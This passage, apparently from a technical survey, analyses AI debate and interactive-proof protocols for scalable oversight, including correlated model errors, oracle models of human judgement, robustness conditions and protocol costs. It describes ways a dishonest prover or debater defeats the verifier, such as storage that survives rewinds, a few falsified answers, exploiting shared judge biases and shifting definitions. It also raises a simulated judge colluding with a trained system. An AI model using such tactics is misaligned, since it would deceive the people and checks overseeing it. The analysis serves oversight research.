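Different models also share mistakes, so replacing repeated runs of one model with runs of several does not make the errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures,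 so the problem may grow as models improve.

The same study tested models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A debate judge that shares a false belief with the dishonest debater would have the same weakness, and repeating the debate would not remove it.

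*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a vote. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but on questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. By calculation, a majority of 15 independent judges, each right only 70% of the time, would be right on 95% of yes-or-no questions. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, since identifying that model takes an answer key. Even so, a developer who assumed the models' errors were independent would have expected a much more accurate vote.

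People also share mistakes, and polling more of them doesn't correct an error that most of them make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to human judgement that is wrong on some queries.

### Why the runs must not share memory

The proof system of Guan and colleagues relies heavily on the verifier's ability to restore the prover to a saved state. The full proof would be far too long to send, so the prover computes it and the verifier asks about a few positions. Before each question, the verifier restores the prover to the moment when the proof was complete. Each answer therefore can't depend on the verifier's other questions, and the answers are the same as if the prover had written the whole proof down in advance.

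Suppose a map has three countries, each bordering the other two, and a prover claims to have coloured it with two colours so that no neighbours match. This is impossible, because at least one of the three borders must have the same colour on both sides. The verifier picks a border at random and asks for the colour of each country on it, restoring the prover to its original state between the two questions. The second answer therefore can't depend on the first question, so the prover's answers amount to a fixed colouring and the verifier catches the lie with probability at least 1/3. After 26 runs, the chance that the verifier has never caught it is at most (2/3)²⁶, or about one in 38,000.

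Suppose the prover keeps a note that remains when the verifier restores the prover's earlier state. It writes down the first country and its colour, reads the note when the second question comes, and gives the other colour. It passes every run, so the soundness error of each run is 1 and repetition does not reduce it. Guan and colleagues state that soundness fails if a cheating prover has external storage that the verifier does not rewind.

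The proof also restores the prover to its initial state before each of the 26 runs, which makes the runs independent, so the error bounds of 1/3 multiply. Remembering an earlier run would not by itself break soundness, for the same reason as in sequential debate. Notes can break it when they carry information from one question to the next within a run. But storage that survives one restoration will usually survive them all, so a developer has to rule out both kinds of memory. An AI model that can write to a file, a database or another running program has such storage, and restoring a snapshot of the model alone would not clear it.

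The implementation that Guan and colleagues tested ran the protocol only once and reached an error below 2⁻⁴⁰ by making more spot checks, with a median of about 76 questions to the oracle. In those tests, the computation's output survived changes to about 31% of the oracle's answers. At that level of robustness, the 26-run version in the proof would need six questions per run, or 26 × 6 = 156 in total.

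## Comparing the judge in the proof with a person

At the end of the prime-counting debate, the verifier tests whether one number is prime, and the proof assumes the test is correct. A person might make a mistake on a number such as 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. Suppose a judge believes that 91 is prime and is right about every other number below 128.

There are 31 primes below 128. If Alice gives that total, Bob can pick the half containing 91 in each of seven rounds, until only 91 is left. Alice's count for it is 0, but the judge thinks 91 is prime, so she loses. Bob can do this in every debate, so a judge who is right about 127 of the 128 numbers always rejects the true total. If Alice instead says 32 and counts 91 as a prime throughout, all her counts match the judge's beliefs and Bob cannot beat her. Optimal play therefore gives the wrong answer with this judge. This doesn't contradict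 Theorem 1, which is about a different judge.

### A judge to suit the problem

In Theorem 1, Irving and colleagues state that for any problem in PSPACE "we can choose a polynomial time judge", so they pick the judge to suit the problem. For the board game Go, the judge knows the rules and can count the score. A developer instead has to start with the people available as judges and bring them whatever questions come up.

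A person can serve as the judge in the proof if someone can write down the rules for judging. An amateur can score a game of Go this way, for example. But for debates in ordinary language, the 2018 paper's sample instruction is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Nobody knows how to write that as a program, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover a judge who tries to follow it.

"Polynomial time" limits how the work grows with the length of the input, not how much work any one input takes. It is easily misread as "about as much work as a person could do", but it doesn't establish whether a person could judge a particular transcript. A person can find out whether a logical formula with five variables has a solution by trying all 32 settings, though nobody knows a polynomial-time procedure that works for formulas of every length. Adding up a list of numbers takes polynomial time,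 but a person adding one number per second would need about 31,700 years to add a trillion of them.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a better model, which separates explicit rules from judgements that nobody can write down as rules. The rules form a program M, such as "ask whether each clause of this contract has a loophole, and accept if every answer is no". An oracle O answers M's queries. It represents human judgement and any other outside information that M uses, such as search results or sensor readings.

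Their theorem for fixed answers holds for every oracle O, including the one that describes the people doing the judging. So we don't need to know how people recognise a loophole, or to find judges who suit the problem.

An oracle is still simpler than a person. Guan and colleagues define it as a fixed function that replies in one step, regardless of earlier questions. A tired reader who approves clause 400 because the first 399 were fine does not fit this definition. The version for uncertain judgement lets answers vary, but each answer must be an independent draw from the same distribution.

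### Why one prover is no longer enough

If someone can write down every rule of a problem, one prover can do as much as two debaters. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems for which a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier. On its own, this theorem suggests that the second debater is unnecessary.

Its proof replaces logic with arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These expressions give the right values when x and y are 0 or 1, and they can also be evaluated at other numbers, which the verifier uses to catch lies.

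For example, the formula "x or y" is true for three of the four settings of x and y. Suppose a prover claims it is true for all four. The arithmetic uses only remainders after division by 101.

1. The prover states how many settings are true for each value of x. The correct expression is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2 and so a total of three. To support a total of four, the prover has to send something else, such as the constant 2.
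2. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 37. The correct expression gives 38 there, and the prover's gives 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the verifier has at most one chance in 101 of picking a value where they agree.
3. They do the same for y. If the verifier picks 58, it works out x + y − xy for x = 37 and y = 58, which is 70, and compares this with the value that the prover's last expression gives.

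The lie succeeds at most 2% of the time (2/101). With some extra steps, the same method covers all of PSPACE.

Now suppose x and y record whether a contract includes each of two optional sentences, and a person's verdict on the resulting contract replaces the formula. The person can judge all four versions of the contract. But in step 3 the verifier would need a verdict on the version where x is 37 and y is 58, and no such contract exists. The verifier could calculate the missing value from the four real verdicts, but it would need all four. For a contract with 60 optional sentences, it would need 2⁶⁰ verdicts.

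Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, meaning that it does not stay true for every oracle, or black box, that all parties might be able to consult. A different proof therefore could not extend the theorem to computations that consult an arbitrary black box.

In the DEBATE = PSPACE proof, the verifier asks people only questions they can answer. Suppose Alice states how many of 2⁶⁰ versions of a contract people would accept. She then gives a count for each half of the versions, and Bob picks the half whose count he disputes. After 60 such choices, one version is left, and the verifier can show it to a person because it is an ordinary contract.

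The same thing happens with a larger class called NEXP, where the evidence for a yes answer may be exponentially long. Without an oracle, a verifier can decide any problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate with each other, even if they cooperate to deceive it. That theorem does not relativise either. With an oracle, a judge can decide problems in NEXP by listening to competing debaters if the protocol allows cross-examination, but this result again assumes that the debaters play optimally.

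The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute has drawn a general rule from such cases, which Chen and colleagues quote: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The team calls this a heuristic and acknowledges that someone may find an application that breaks it. Such an exception could be good news, because methods that do not relativise are often stronger. The rule is meant for verifiers that resemble people, so it need not apply when a computer can check answers by exact rules.

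Relativising is also only a necessary condition. Giving everyone the same oracle models the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machines, such as a debater's inability to find the factors of a large number. The team suggests adding another oracle to model those limits.

Some oracles have enough structure for the algebraic method to work. Chen and colleagues give a single-prover protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, in which the verifier queries the oracle once. Anyone who has a whole database can convert it into such a polynomial, but nobody has a complete table of human judgements to convert.

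### What counts as correct

In the oracle model, the correct answer is whatever M outputs when O answers its queries. If O is the judge who believes 91 is prime, the correct total is 32, and the honest strategy is to say 32. "Honest" in these theorems therefore means consistent with the oracle's answers, which may be false.

A developer sometimes wants agreement with people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a contract, whose meaning depends in the worst case on how a court reads it. But whether caffeine helps students learn doesn't depend on what reviewers think of the studies. If the reviewers all overlook the same flaw, a debater who describes it accurately will lose, and the protocol will still be sound relative to its oracle.

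Guan and colleagues tested their proof system on a computation that shows the difference on a small scale. Its oracle is an image classifier that takes six pixels of a handwritten digit and outputs yes or no for whether they suggest, for example, a 7. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and reports whether most of the outputs are yes. A successful proof establishes that most of the classifier's outputs would be yes, but the image may still show a 1.

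Buhl and colleagues treat these two matters separately in their safety case sketch. They imagine a process that explores every argument and counterargument and has judges evaluate each final claim, though it would take too many resources to run. A developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same outputs as this process, and separately that those outputs are mostly true. A debate theorem can help only with the first task.

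Even judges who are right about every claim they see may not be enough for the second, because a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims. One subclaim might be that 90% of patients recovered, where "recovered" means that they left hospital. Another might be that patients who recovered have no symptoms. Each is true under its own definition, but together they suggest that 90% of patients have no symptoms. A judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice that the definition changed. Buhl and colleagues say that cross-examination avoids this problem but prover-estimator debate does not.

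The model also assumes that debaters can predict human judgement accurately. In the safety case, a simulated judge decides the debates, so it must predict human judgement too, and its errors relative to real people need a separate limit. Buhl and colleagues worry most that the simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They would look for evidence that it is unable to do this, but leave open whether such an argument can work for a capable model.

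### What one false answer can do

With an oracle, a single prover could still list every question and answer in a computation and let the verifier check a few at random. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no method of this kind works for every computation. The ROM is the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random.

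Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) explain the difficulty in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*. A cheating prover can run the computation correctly except for one false oracle answer. Every later step follows correctly from that answer, so the verifier can detect the false answer only by asking the oracle the same question. The result therefore rules out verifiers that ask far fewer questions than the computation does. It holds even if the verifier and prover exchange messages, and even if the prover has limited computing power.

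Now suppose the judge is right about every number, and a prover claims there are 32 primes below 128. The prover's list is correct except that it calls 91 prime. Ten random checks have about an 8% chance of finding the error, and a 99% chance takes 127 checks. In a debate, Bob points the verifier to 91. The impossibility result doesn't apply to debate because debate's soundness relies on an honest Bob to find the false answer.

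### Answers that survive a few errors

A single prover can be enough if the final answer does not depend on any one judgement. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the computation's output.

The exact number of primes below 128 is not robust, but the answer to "Are more than half of the numbers below 128 not prime?" is much more so, because 97 of them are not prime. To change that answer to no, a prover has to give false answers about at least 33 numbers, just over a quarter of the list. Ten random checks would then miss every false answer only about 5% of the time. The number of checks needed depends on ε, not on the length of the list, so a list of a million numbers with the same share of false answers would need no more.

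The simplest of the protocols from Chen and colleagues is for computations that fix all their questions in advance. It runs as follows:

1. The prover carries out the computation and records each question and answer.
2. The prover and verifier run a proof of proximity, which is a proof that some record close to this one would make the computation accept. At the end, the verifier knows which few entries it needs to read.
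3. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts their questions to the oracle to check the answers.
4. The prover proves separately that these are the questions the computation really asks.

If the claim is false, the computation rejects on the true record, and robustness means that it also rejects on every record close to the true one. So the proof of proximity will probably fail if the entries are genuine. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to catch entries that are not genuine.

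When later questions depend on earlier answers, one false answer can change all the questions that follow. If a judge wrongly says that a study was not randomised, for example, the next question may be about a different study. The definition of robustness counts as errors only the answers that are false for the question actually asked, so a correct reply to the new question is not another error. The protocol also needs the prover to send short checksums of its records at the start, so that it can't adjust earlier entries to suit the verifier's later questions.

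Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural condition for human judgement because people make mistakes, and an output that changes when a few of their answers change is not very meaningful. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking the majority view of several people.

Redundancy helps less with the paper's opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and one loophole, and the computation takes the majority view of 101 people on each clause. Even if everyone polled recognises the loophole, a prover can hide it by falsifying 51 of the 101,000 answers. The computation can therefore be robust only for ε below about 0.0005, and the verifier needs roughly 2,000 questions, which is far fewer than 101,000 but twice as many as asking one person about each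 clause. Random checks are good at detecting a contract with many bad clauses, but finding a single loophole requires an opponent who can point to it.

The checks must also be hard to predict, because a prover who can tell which answers the verifier will check can keep those true and falsify the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai study proofs that consist of one short message, which the prover can update as the computation goes on. For robust computations, their verifier needs a secret key that hides which answers it will check. They prove that without the key, soundness fails even for a plain majority vote if the public information is short and the verifier asks few questions and makes no random choices.

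In their alternative, the oracle digitally signs each answer, and the prover shows that the computation used only signed answers. The verifier doesn't have to query the oracle, and the method needs neither robustness nor a secret key. But a signature proves only where an answer came from, so a mistaken expert can sign a false one. This approach suits databases better than human judgement, because the prover has to collect a signed answer to every question and can't substitute predictions of what people would say.

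### Small shifts in every answer

Debate with uncertain human judgement needs a different condition, because every estimate of the share of people who would say yes will be slightly off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if another oracle replaces O, the probability that the computation outputs yes must change by less than K times the largest change in the probability of any single oracle answer.

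They compare a mean with an exclusive-or, which is 1 if the number of yes answers is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose 1,000 people each have a definite answer, and each person's estimated probability of answering yes is off by 0.1 percentage points. The mean moves by at most 0.1 points, but the exclusive-or of 1,000 answers drawn from those probabilities is wrong 43% of the time, close to the 50% of a coin toss. K is about 1 for a computation that reports the answer of one person picked at random, and about 1,000 for the exclusive-or (arithmetic).

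This condition explains one of the figures behind the 3/5 bound. In the proof, the shares that Alice states are within 1/(150K) of the true ones, so the combined effect of the errors on the outcome is below 1/150, which the proof subtracts from 2/3. A larger K requires more accurate shares, and the number of people the verifier must poll grows with K². At worst, K can be about T for a computation of T steps, but the theorem saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

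Robustness allows a few answers to be completely wrong, while the Lipschitz condition allows every answer to be slightly off. In the contract example, if the computation asks one person about each of the 1,000 clauses and accepts only if all of them approve, K is about 1,000. Asking 101 people about each clause and taking the majority brings K below 30 (arithmetic), because a small shift in opinion rarely overturns a majority. The same redundancy did little for robustness, since a prover can put all its false answers on one clause.

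The debate theorem for fixed answers requires neither condition, because an honest Bob can point to the single bad clause.

### Mistakes that all judges share

The robustness and Lipschitz conditions both measure errors against the oracle O. Robustness limits how far the prover's record may depart from the answers O would give, and the Lipschitz condition limits the effect of misestimating O's probabilities. If everyone shares a false belief, that belief is part of O, so neither condition counts it as an error.

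If every judge thinks odd numbers are prime and even numbers are not, each judge is right about 93 of the 128 numbers, or 73%. But each would call exactly 64 of them not prime, so the answer to "Are more than half not prime?" changes from yes to no. If a judge made the same proportion of errors at random, the answer would still be right more than 99% of the time (arithmetic). With the shared belief, the protocols, working as designed, would confirm the wrong answer.

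A developer could instead measure the judges against the truth. Robustness then gives some protection, because this computation can tolerate up to 32 wrong answers and the mistake about 91 causes only one. However, a shared bias affects every question of the same kind, and the belief about odd numbers causes 35 errors, which is over the limit. The debater who writes the argument can also choose what the judges have to decide, so a dishonest debater can fill it with the kinds of claim that people wrongly accept.

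The Lipschitz condition gives less protection here. If 80% of people approve a study that nobody should approve, the probability for that answer is off by 0.8. With K = 1, the condition would let the probability of the final verdict change by almost 0.8, and if K is 1.25 or more, it would allow any change.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their theorem for uncertain judgement only partly deals with human fallibility. They pose an open problem about an oracle that is wrong on some questions. In one version the oracle is wrong on a limited but arbitrary set of questions, and in the other it is wrong on a random set. A shared bias is not random, so only the first version could cover it.

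Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so their safety case requires a limit only on systematic error. In mathematics, a developer could compare human verdicts with known answers, though judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere. In fields without known answers, a developer could look for familiar biases but would miss unfamiliar ones, and nobody knows how much systematic error would be acceptable. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues restrict the AI system to research questions that involve no value judgements, partly because they expect less systematic bias there.

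They call good human input one of the most challenging parts of the case. Their ideas include better tools for judges, more care in choosing who judges and how many judges to use, and a rule letting debaters block types of claim on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. That rule would work only if someone knew which types those are.

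## Turning a complexity class into a cost

Suppose two debaters argue about how many primes have at most 200 bits. The verifier has to check about 200 subtractions and test one number at the end. An honest Alice has to know the count, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take her about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. At a billion billion steps per second, that would take about 40,000 years. Theorem 1 covers this problem even though no existing machine could play Alice's part.

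### What the equality leaves out

DEBATE = PSPACE means that a problem has a debate protocol, with polynomially many turns and a polynomial-time judge, exactly when a procedure with polynomial memory can solve it. The equality doesn't limit the debaters' running time. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory can run for up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps before it repeats a state. In the halving debate about such a run, the verifier reads about 1,000 states of 1,000 bits each, or a million bits, but the debaters have to know what the machine does at steps it would never reach in practice.

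"Polynomial" also leaves the exponent and any constant factor unspecified. A judge who needs n² steps and one who needs n¹⁰ both count as polynomial-time, but on a 1,000-bit input the first takes a million steps and the second takes 10³⁰. A developer can't tell from a class equality which of the two applies.

Irving and colleagues call their class arguments "analogies only" and add that "we do not expect tractable machine learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE". They use the analogy to argue that, at least in theory, supervision need not be the bottleneck, and the limits would come from the models and people's ability to train them.

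The same passage places #P, the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions, strictly inside PSPACE, which no one has proved. Every problem in #P can be solved with polynomial memory, so #P is inside PSPACE. But the ability to count solutions is also enough to solve every problem in P, so proving that the containment is strict would prove that PSPACE is larger than P, which is still an open question. Theorem 1 doesn't depend on this, but a reader could wrongly conclude that debate has been proved to solve problems that counting can't.

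The equality has nothing to do with training either. Chen, Foster and Hazan (2023) study how players can learn in repeated games with a huge number of possible moves, with debate as a main example. Existing learning algorithms for such games need computation per step that grows polynomially with the number of moves. If a move is a message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible moves, so running these algorithms is infeasible. Chen, Foster and Hazan give an algorithm for players who can consult an oracle, which represents an AI agent, not human judgement. The algorithm leaves the difficult part to the oracle, so a developer still has to find out whether a real model can do it.

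### Four costs to list separately

To estimate the resources a debate needs from a theorem, a reader can write down four quantities: the honest debater's time, the verifier's time, the number of questions to people, and the number of rounds. The next table lists these for the 2018 protocol and for doubly-efficient debate. T is the number of steps the computation takes when nobody has to be convinced of the result, S is the memory it uses, l is the length of one question to the oracle, and K measures how sensitive the outcome is to small shifts in people's answers. The entries for doubly-efficient debate leave out constant factors, except where the number of questions is "at most one".

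| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Questions to people | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, any problem in PSPACE | No limit | Polynomial in n | Not counted separately | Polynomial in n |
| 2018, counting primes of up to n bits | About 2^(n/2) | n subtractions and one primality test | None, since a computer can test the number | n |
| Doubly-efficient, by halving | T log T | S log T | At most one | log T |
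| Doubly-efficient, fixed answers, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | At most one | One |
| Doubly-efficient, uncertain answers, with cross-examination | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² | T |

The halving protocol in the third row is essentially the 2018 debate about a long computation, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the debaters' time in terms of T and consider only computations in which T is polynomial, so an honest debater can carry them out.

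Take a computation of a million steps (T) that uses 10,000 bits of memory (S) and asks questions of 8,000 bits, about 1,000 characters. Ignoring constants, the honest debater needs 20 million steps. The verifier needs 200,000 with halving and 160,000 with cross-examination. The best single-prover method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite takes the verifier about S² steps (100 million here) times some power of log T, and it doesn't work with an oracle. Whether a single-prover method can reduce the S² to S is an open question.

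One round is enough when the answers are fixed, but when they are uncertain, the debaters go through the computation one step at a time, because each random choice depends on the ones before it. At one second per round, a million rounds would take about 12 days.

T may also leave out the hardest part of the work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a version of their theorem for problems in which a model first proposes a solution and then defends it. There, T is the time needed to check the solution. The theorem assumes that the honest debater already has one, so its claim that the debater is efficient doesn't cover the search. For a logical formula with 100 variables, checking whether given values satisfy it takes a few hundred steps, while finding values that do may mean trying up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

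### When a constant is 20 million

In slides for a conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the lack of "tight quantitative bounds" on the number of queries to human judgement as one shortcoming of earlier theory. A later slide gives their own result as "Only O(1) queries to human judgement". O(1) means the number of queries is at most some constant that doesn't grow with T, but it doesn't specify the constant.

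With fixed answers the number is one, because the verifier checks a single step.

With uncertain answers the verifier has to estimate what share of people would say yes, which takes a poll. The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues print sets d = 150K, rounded up, and has the verifier draw 192 × d² × log 100 samples. The proof uses the natural logarithm, so for K = 1 the poll comes to

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million answers.

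At a minute per answer, one poll in one debate takes about 166 years of full-time work. The verifier takes the poll only if Bob stops the debate, so some debates need no poll, but a dishonest Bob can always force one.

The figure also grows with K². For a contract of 1,000 clauses, with a majority of 101 people on each clause, K can be close to 30, and the poll would need about 18 billion answers, more than twice the number of people alive. The theorem's count is of order K², but the paper's overview table lists O(1) human judgements for both fixed and uncertain answers, and the slides also leave out K.

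Without debate, people carrying out the whole plan themselves would give at most T answers. For K = 1, the printed protocol therefore saves human effort only when T exceeds about 20 million. A literature review that calls for 10,000 judgements would require about 2,000 times as many human answers with the debate as without it.

None of this means that debate needs 20 million answers. The constants 150 and 192 come from a proof whose purpose was to show that some fixed number is enough, and round numbers with plenty of slack make such a proof easier to write and check. Reworking it shows how much slack there is (arithmetic, for K = 1):

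- The proof uses a form of the Chernoff bound, an inequality that limits how far a sample average strays from the truth. Hoeffding's inequality does the same job with a sixth of the samples, or 3.3 million.
- The proof allows the debaters' stated shares to change the outcome by at most 1/150. An allowance of 1/48 still leaves completeness at 3/5 and soundness error at 2/5. With d = 48, the poll falls to about 340,000.
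- Those figures are for the least reliable plan that the theorem covers, one that just clears 2/3 on true claims. If the full plan would accept 99% of true claims and 1% of false ones, d = 3 is enough, and the poll needs about 1,300 answers.

A better protocol might need even fewer. The theorem establishes that the number doesn't grow with T, but a developer who wants a budget has to recalculate the number for the plan at hand.

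The constants printed in the paper differ from those in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the computer-checked version of the proof in Lean. The Lean version also uses somewhat different rules, taking its random numbers from an outside source instead of having each debater supply one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to "trust the formalized constants". They also say that they formalised the proof mainly to learn Lean, and Irving announced it as "a fairly simple theorem". Nobody was trying to find the smallest poll, so anyone quoting an exact figure should say which version it comes from.

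The honest debaters draw even more samples than the verifier. In each round they draw 192 × d² × log(100T) samples from their own predictions of human answers. For K = 1 and T = 1,000, that is about 50 million per round and 50 billion per debate. A language model that could output the share directly would avoid this sampling, but someone would have to show that its outputs are accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

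To reduce the human time needed, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. People would then answer only enough questions to train and check the predictor, however many debates followed. This could make the demand on human time manageable, but it replaces the theorem's poll of real people with a predictor that can make errors.

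### The estimator's budget

In prover-estimator debate the expensive player is Bob. The soundness half of the theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* promises a suitable Bob whose size is of order

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims per round, n the length of the input, d the number of rounds and η the error allowed in Alice's payoff. Size here means the number of gates in a circuit, each of which may consult Alice's strategy.

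The factors come from how the proof builds Bob. He must assign a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of answers, so q appears in an exponent. He starts by treating all combinations as equally likely. Whenever a test available to Alice can distinguish his probabilities from the true ones by more than a small margin, the construction corrects them slightly. The number of corrections grows with the inverse square of that margin. Since the d rounds share the total allowance η, the margin is about η/d, which gives the factor d²/η².

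Now take four subclaims per round, ten rounds, an input of 1,000 bits and ρ = 2. To tell an Alice who is always right from one who is right 90% of the time, η has to be about 1/20,480. Then:

- q × 2^(3q) = 4 × 4,096 = 16,384
- n × d² = 1,000 × 100 = 100,000
- 1/η² = 20,480² ≈ 4.2 × 10⁸

The product is about 7 × 10¹⁷. The full argument, with every subclaim expanded, has 4¹⁰ leaves, or about a million. If every gate were a call to Alice's model and a computer made a million calls per second, Bob would need about 22,000 years. Reading out the full argument at the same rate would take about one second.

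This is an upper bound with its hidden constant set to 1, so it doesn't show that Bob must be this large. A trained model might learn good probabilities without anything like this construction, just as a weather forecaster can be well calibrated without correcting every possible bias in turn. The paper leaves open whether a matching lower bound exists. Until someone finds one, or trains an estimator and measures it, the theorem supports only the claim that about 7 × 10¹⁷ gates would be enough.

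The paper claims a saving over the full argument when ρ is much smaller than q. For the result to stay meaningful, η must shrink in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1). Because the bound contains 1/η², each extra round multiplies it by about ρ², while the number of leaves is multiplied by q. With many rounds, the bound can be smaller than the number of leaves only if ρ² is less than q.

The next table applies this to steps with four subclaims, all of them true. It counts the resources needed for a whole debate, so d³ replaces d². As before, n is 1,000 and the target is to tell 90% accuracy from 100% (arithmetic).

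| Subclaims needed for the conclusion | ρ | Growth of the bound per round | Rounds before the bound beats the full argument | Leaves at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four | 1 | × 1 | 22 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Any two | 4/3 | × 1.8 | 41 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Any three | 2 | × 4 | Never | – |
| All four | 4 | × 16 | Never | – |

The number of leaves quadruples each round in every row. The worked example with ρ = 2 is the borderline case, in which both amounts of work grow at the same rate and the bound never catches up. Even in the first row, where three of the four subclaims are spare, there is no saving until the argument has about 20 trillion leaves.

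Two of the paper's examples fall outside the range. One is the standard way to break up any computation, by claiming that the first half and the second half are both correct. Here q = 2 and ρ = 2, so for a computation of T steps the bound grows at least as fast as T². The other is the drug that two thirds of studies support, where ρ is 4, so a saving would require more than 16 subclaims per round. If 60 studies were the subclaims of a single step, the factor 2^(3q) alone would be about 10⁵⁴.

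A person judges only one small claim in each prover-estimator debate, in the last round, however much computation Bob uses. A developer with cheap computing and expensive experts might therefore accept a Bob who needs more computation than the full argument, but not 700 billion times as much.

### Reading 43 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, measures another cost, the number of bits the verifier has to read. They call the smallest number that suffices for a problem its debate query complexity. Their main theorem is that the problems in PSPACE/poly are exactly those for which this number is O(log n). The suffix "/poly" means that the verifier may also use a reference table of polynomial length that can depend only on the input's length.

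The method applies cross-examination to the verifier's own work. Suppose an ordinary debate already exists and a circuit of m logic gates would decide its outcome.

1. The debaters hold the original debate.
2. One of them then writes down the value of every gate in the verifier's circuit.
3. The other names a gate whose stated value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points out that the final output favours its own side.
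4. The verifier reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ m bits, and then three more bits: the gate's value and its two inputs.

The verifier reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total. For an input of n = 1 million bits and a circuit of n² gates, m is 10¹², so the verifier reads 43 bits and the debater in step 2 has to write a trillion bits.

In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits requires only about 20 queries, regardless of how complex the problem is. Twenty is log₂ of a million, which is the lower bound for any problem in which every input bit matters. A verifier who reads 20 bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach at most 2²⁰ − 1 different positions, and it must be able to reach all million input bits. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit. It is 43 bits for n² gates and 63 for n³, so the difficulty of judging does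 affect the upper bound, through the exponent. A randomised verifier with an error of at most 1/3 does little better than a deterministic one, since it still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17 here.

It may be hard to close the gap between 20 and 43 by raising the lower bound. A proof that a problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that the problem needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, but the best known lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n gates.

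From these small numbers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the "human cost thus scales with log(n)". That would follow if human work consisted of reading bits. But about 40 of the 43 bits are an address, and the other three are used to check one logic gate. A computer can do both the lookup and the check, so a person adds nothing to this procedure.

Human judgment can take a long time even when the answer is short. A lawyer may spend an hour deciding whether a clause contains a loophole, though the answer is one bit. Doubly-efficient debate counts this as one query of length l, which measures how much there is to read but not how long a competent person has to think.

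Cross-examination also needs a circuit for the verifier that is known to everyone. Nobody has one for a lawyer, but a language model acting as judge does have one. If its verdict took 10¹⁵ gates, the verifier would read 53 bits. But a successful check would establish only that the model's calculations were carried out correctly, which a working computer does anyway, and not that its verdict was right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions to a human oracle, judges whose workings the debaters can't exploit, and debaters with limited computing power as open problems. Their theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited power, so it doesn't account for how much computation they use.

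### A crossover that someone measured

An asymptotic time saving begins at some computation size, and the surest way to find that size is to run the protocol. Guan and colleagues ran their proof system, in which the verifier can restore the single prover to an earlier state. In theory, the verifier's running time depends on the lengths of the input and output and on how many wrong oracle answers the computation tolerates, but hardly at all on the size of the computation. That running time excludes a one-time preparation that takes about as long as the computation itself, so for a general circuit the verifier saves time only when the circuit is used repeatedly.

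In one of their two experiments, they compared their method with Flock, a fast existing proof system for computations without an oracle. Flock's prover uses hash functions to commit to its messages. The new prover doesn't need to, because the verifier can restore it, and it was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. On the largest task it took 10.6 seconds, compared with Flock's 19.8. Part of the gain comes from a weaker security target, which is enough when the verifier observes every attempt to cheat. Statements about complexity classes leave out factors of two, which can determine whether anyone uses a system.

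The other experiment computed the majority vote over an image classifier's answers, with the classifier as the oracle. Guan and colleagues timed the verifier, the prover and direct evaluation, which means computing the vote without a proof. The times below are medians, some calculated from the ratios they report.

| Oracle questions in the computation | Direct evaluation | Verifier | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
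| 256 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 65,536 | 0.015 ms | 0.7 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 4.2 million | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms | 58 ms |
| 16.8 million | 3.8 ms | 1.5 ms | 227 ms |
| 67.1 million | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 912 ms |

For the smallest computation, checking the proof took about 7,000 times as long as evaluating the computation directly. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation only at about seven million oracle questions, and at the largest size it took an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation on all the larger computations. The verifier's time also grew faster than it has to in theory, because the implementation uses a simpler layout for the proof.

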